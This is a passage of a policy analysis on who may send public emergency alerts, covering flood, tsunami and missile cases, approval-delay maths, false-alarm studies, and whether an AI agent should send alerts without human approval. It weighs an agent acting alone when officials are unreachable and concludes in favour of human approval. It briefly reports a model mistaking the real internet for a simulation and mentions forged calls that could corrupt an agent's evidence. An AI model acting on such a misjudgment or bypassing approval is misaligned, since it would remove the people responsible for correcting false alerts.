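| Missile report to a state agency | 0.02 | 100*F* | 0.9 | 44% | 5.3 minutes |

When the evidence of a flood is strong, requiring human approval almost always does more harm than it prevents. An approver who wrongly blocks 2 percent of good alerts is at about forty times the limit, even if they decide instantly. When the evidence is uncertain, the limit is 4.5 percent, so the same approver uses up 2 percentage points of it through wrong blocks and has about 90 seconds to decide.

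The missile report allows a longer check than either flood, even though there is far less time before impact, because most such reports would be false. An approver therefore has many errors to catch and few real warnings to delay.

The chance that no approver can be reached also counts toward *d*. If one approver in ten cannot be reached before the flood arrives, the approval step loses at least 10 percent of the benefit, which is too much for either flood case. Naming several people who can each approve an alert would often help more than a faster screen.

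A second approver should be judged separately, by how much that person adds to the first. In the earlier illustration where the approvers share some mistakes, the second approver raised the share of bad alerts caught from 90 to 96.5 percent and the share of good alerts blocked from 2 to 4 percent. Adding the second approver is worthwhile if (1 − *p*) × 0.065*F* is greater than *p* × 0.02*L*. For the uncertain flood, this requires *L* to be less than 3.25*F*, but *L* is 20*F*, so the second approver does harm. For the missile report, the second approver is worthwhile as long as *L* is below about 159*F*. These figures assume that a disagreement stops the alert for good. A second approver looks better if the two can settle the disagreement within a minute.

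#### What is hard to measure

The calculation is simple, but a county will not know most of its inputs. The probability *p* is easiest to estimate for a common trigger, such as a gauge passing a certain height, because past readings show how often a flood followed. There is no such record for an agent's judgment of a jumble of radio calls. An agent could estimate the probability itself, but before relying on these estimates, the county would have to compare many of them with what happened.

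The benefit *L* depends on what people do with the alert. Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River, had more than two hours between the federal warning and the worst of the flooding. The Texas committees concluded that the camp had ample opportunity to evacuate but did not. Twenty-seven campers and counselors died. An additional local alert might or might not have prompted the staff to act.

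*L* also rarely falls at a steady rate. If people need 20 minutes to reach high ground, a five-minute check does little harm when the tsunami is three hours away but could be fatal when it is 22 minutes away. A county should estimate how long its residents need to escape, then count back from the expected arrival time to find the latest time an alert can go out.

The harm from a false alert, *F*, includes traffic accidents, fear and the danger of moving hospital patients unnecessarily. Officials may weigh this harm differently from the public. Hawaii fired the officer who sent the false missile alert, and officials who remember that have a personal reason to wait for more evidence. The hardest part of *F* to estimate is how much a false alert reduces the effectiveness of later ones.

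### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

Kerr County officials had been reluctant to "cry wolf" before the 2025 flood, according to *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems*, an Associated Press report carried by KTBB. Their fear that false alarms would make people less likely to heed later warnings is reasonable, but studies of American tornado warnings have produced different estimates of how large this effect is.

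*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties in areas with different false alarm ratios, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. It found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found in a survey that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But a county's actual ratio did not predict what its residents believed it to be, which makes it harder to explain how the false alarms changed their behavior.

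*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found that actual false alarm ratios did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Deaths and injuries are harder to misreport than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in housing, poverty or the kind of storms they get. A moderate effect seems more likely than none. The effect may be smaller when a storm narrowly misses an area than when officials send an alert by mistake, but these studies do not settle that question.

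Even a small loss of trust limits how large *L* can be relative to *F*. If one false alert makes 1 percent of people ignore the next real warning of the same kind, it loses at least 1 percent of what that warning would have saved. *L* then cannot be more than 100 times *F*. If 5 percent ignore the warning, the limit is 20 times. The case for sending alerts on weak evidence therefore depends on people still heeding warnings after false alerts, and an agent that sent many such alerts could make them stop.

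Warning fatigue is a poor explanation for what happened at Camp Mystic, because Texas's state climatologist counted only two flash flood warnings for the camp during its summer seasons between October 2007 and July 2025. Fatigue may have affected officials more than the public. The county's coordinator testified that the forecasts had looked much like earlier ones that were not followed by flooding.

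When floods returned in July 2026, Kerr County sent four phone alerts, the city of Kerrville sent one, and three new sirens sounded. One Kerrville resident told the Associated Press that people would rather have too many warnings. That is understandable a year after a disaster, but opinions could change after several years of alerts without another one.

### Who should be able to send, by hazard and time

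Besides automatic sending and approval, a county could give officials a veto. Software announces that an alert will go out in, say, 60 seconds, and sends it unless an official stops it. If the only official who can respond is asleep, requiring approval can lose the whole benefit of the warning, while a veto delays the warning by a minute. However, a false alert would also go out while that official slept.

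| Hazard | Time to act | Who may send | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake shaking | Seconds | Automatic, under a fixed rule | Any human check would use up the warning time |
| Flash flood or dam failure that two separate sensors detect | Minutes | A fixed rule, with a 60-second human veto | Strong evidence, and officials may be asleep |
| Tsunami from an earthquake just offshore | Minutes | A fixed rule tied to the federal warning, with a 60-second human veto | Waves may arrive before officials can confer |
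| Wildfire or levee evacuation | Tens of minutes to hours | One approver, from several people on duty | Someone has to judge roads, zones and conflicting reports |
| Tsunami from across the ocean | Hours | One approver, after checking with the federal center | A short check costs little, as Washington's mistaken sirens suggest |
| Missile attack | 12 to 15 minutes | Two approvers in the same room | Genuine attacks are very rare, and a mistake frightens everyone |
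| Nuclear plant accident affecting a whole state | Usually hours | Two approvers | A false alert reaches millions, and there is usually time to phone the plant |

The right level depends on more than time, as the missile row shows. A hazard can also move between rows. If one of the two flood sensors fails, the evidence is weaker, so the software should go back to requiring an approver. If the levee has visibly broken, a single officer should be able to send the alert at once.

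The "fixed rule" in the table is ordinary software that compares readings with a threshold and fills in a template. It is harder to decide whether a language model should have the same power.

### Whether an agent should ever send alone

#### The case for

Fixed rules work only where someone has installed the right sensors. The South Fork of the Guadalupe, where Camp Mystic stands, had no river gauge upstream of Hunt, so no gauge rule could have warned the camp before the flood reached it. Other evidence was available. The Weather Service had issued its warning at 1:14, and a caller from a resort near the camp reported high water at 2:53. By 3:30 water was covering roads and a family was on a roof asking for an air rescue.

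An agent could have combined the call transcripts, radar and federal warnings while the two dispatchers were answering phones. An evacuation alert sent at 3:30 would have gone out 91 minutes before the county's. Under the rule above, almost no approval delay is worth accepting when the evidence is that strong. Requiring approval when the people who could give it are asleep would leave the public unprotected in order to prevent a fairly unlikely mistake.

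The permission could also be very narrow. The agent might be allowed to send an alert only after a federal flash flood warning and three emergency calls from different phone numbers, and only if several officials had failed to answer. It could send just one alert, using an approved template, to a small area already on the flood map. The worst mistake would then be waking a few thousand people whom the Weather Service had already told to expect flooding.

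#### The case against

The same timeline supports a less risky solution, in which an agent prepares the alert and a person approves it. The delays came mainly from noticing the danger, relaying information and preparing the alert, and an agent can help with all three. In Kerr County, the sergeant on duty approved the request in a minute. If an agent had brought that sergeant a finished alert at 3:30, and the software had sent it upon approval, the county would have saved 90 of the 91 minutes. In Altadena, an agent that proposed zones to the chief at 2:18 could have saved most of the 67 minutes without any power to send alerts itself.

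A model's evidence is also easier to corrupt than a gauge's. Several people could phone in the same false report, or one hoaxer could call from three numbers. The agent might also misjudge its situation, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it mistook the real internet for a simulation. None of the research on alert writing or agent permissions has tested how often an agent would send a false alert under pressure, so nobody can yet put a reliable value for *p* into the rule.

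An officer's misunderstanding in Honolulu alarmed one state, but if hundreds of counties used the same model, one flaw or misleading news report could lead many of them to send false alerts on the same night. That would make *F* much larger than any single county had estimated.

Finally, people may prepare less if they expect the agent to act. A county might stop paying for a night officer. The condition "several officials failed to answer" would then be true every night, and the emergency exception would become the normal way of sending alerts.

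For now, the case against letting an agent send alerts without approval is stronger. Where good sensors exist, a fixed rule can send the urgent warning, and it is much easier to test than an agent. Where they don't, the agent should assemble the evidence, prepare the alert and call a list of approvers until someone answers. If a county still can't reach anyone, it needs another approver, perhaps a neighboring county's duty officer, more urgently than it needs an agent that can send alerts alone. Good results in realistic trials, including trials with forged calls, could change this conclusion.

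#### Who answers for the result

FEMA's agreement with Fort Bend County makes the county accountable for every digital signature used on its behalf, so the county could not avoid responsibility by blaming an AI agent. Individual responsibility is less clear, because the official who turned the agent on, the manager who wrote its limits and the company that supplied it could each blame the others.

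After the Texas flood, legislators could question the judge, the coordinator and the sheriff in public. Representative Drew Darby told the hearing that people with titles had not acted in time. A model cannot lose its job or feel ashamed, and its explanation of a decision may not describe what caused it. These limits are a good reason to require a responsible person, but it does not follow that the person must approve each alert. An officer who has ten seconds to click "yes" to an agent's proposal would take the blame without a real chance to judge it.

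Responsibility for automatic alerts is better attached to the advance decision to allow them. A named official should sign the rule that allows them, including the thresholds, area and hours, and should be required to renew it before each flood season. That official needs to understand the rule, but Texas counties can still appoint emergency coordinators with no formal training because bills to change this failed in 2025, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. New equipment does not settle who is responsible. When Kerr County presented its new flood warning system, some residents still wanted to know who would be responsible for it, according to *One year after Hill Country floods, UGRA and Kerr County roll out* (Morgan, 2026).

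The official who sets the alert thresholds should be accountable for failures to warn the public as well as for false alerts. Otherwise, the safest choice for their career would be to set every threshold too high. To support this accountability, the software should record each alert that it or an agent prepared but nobody sent, along with the evidence available at the time and the names of the people it tried to reach for approval.
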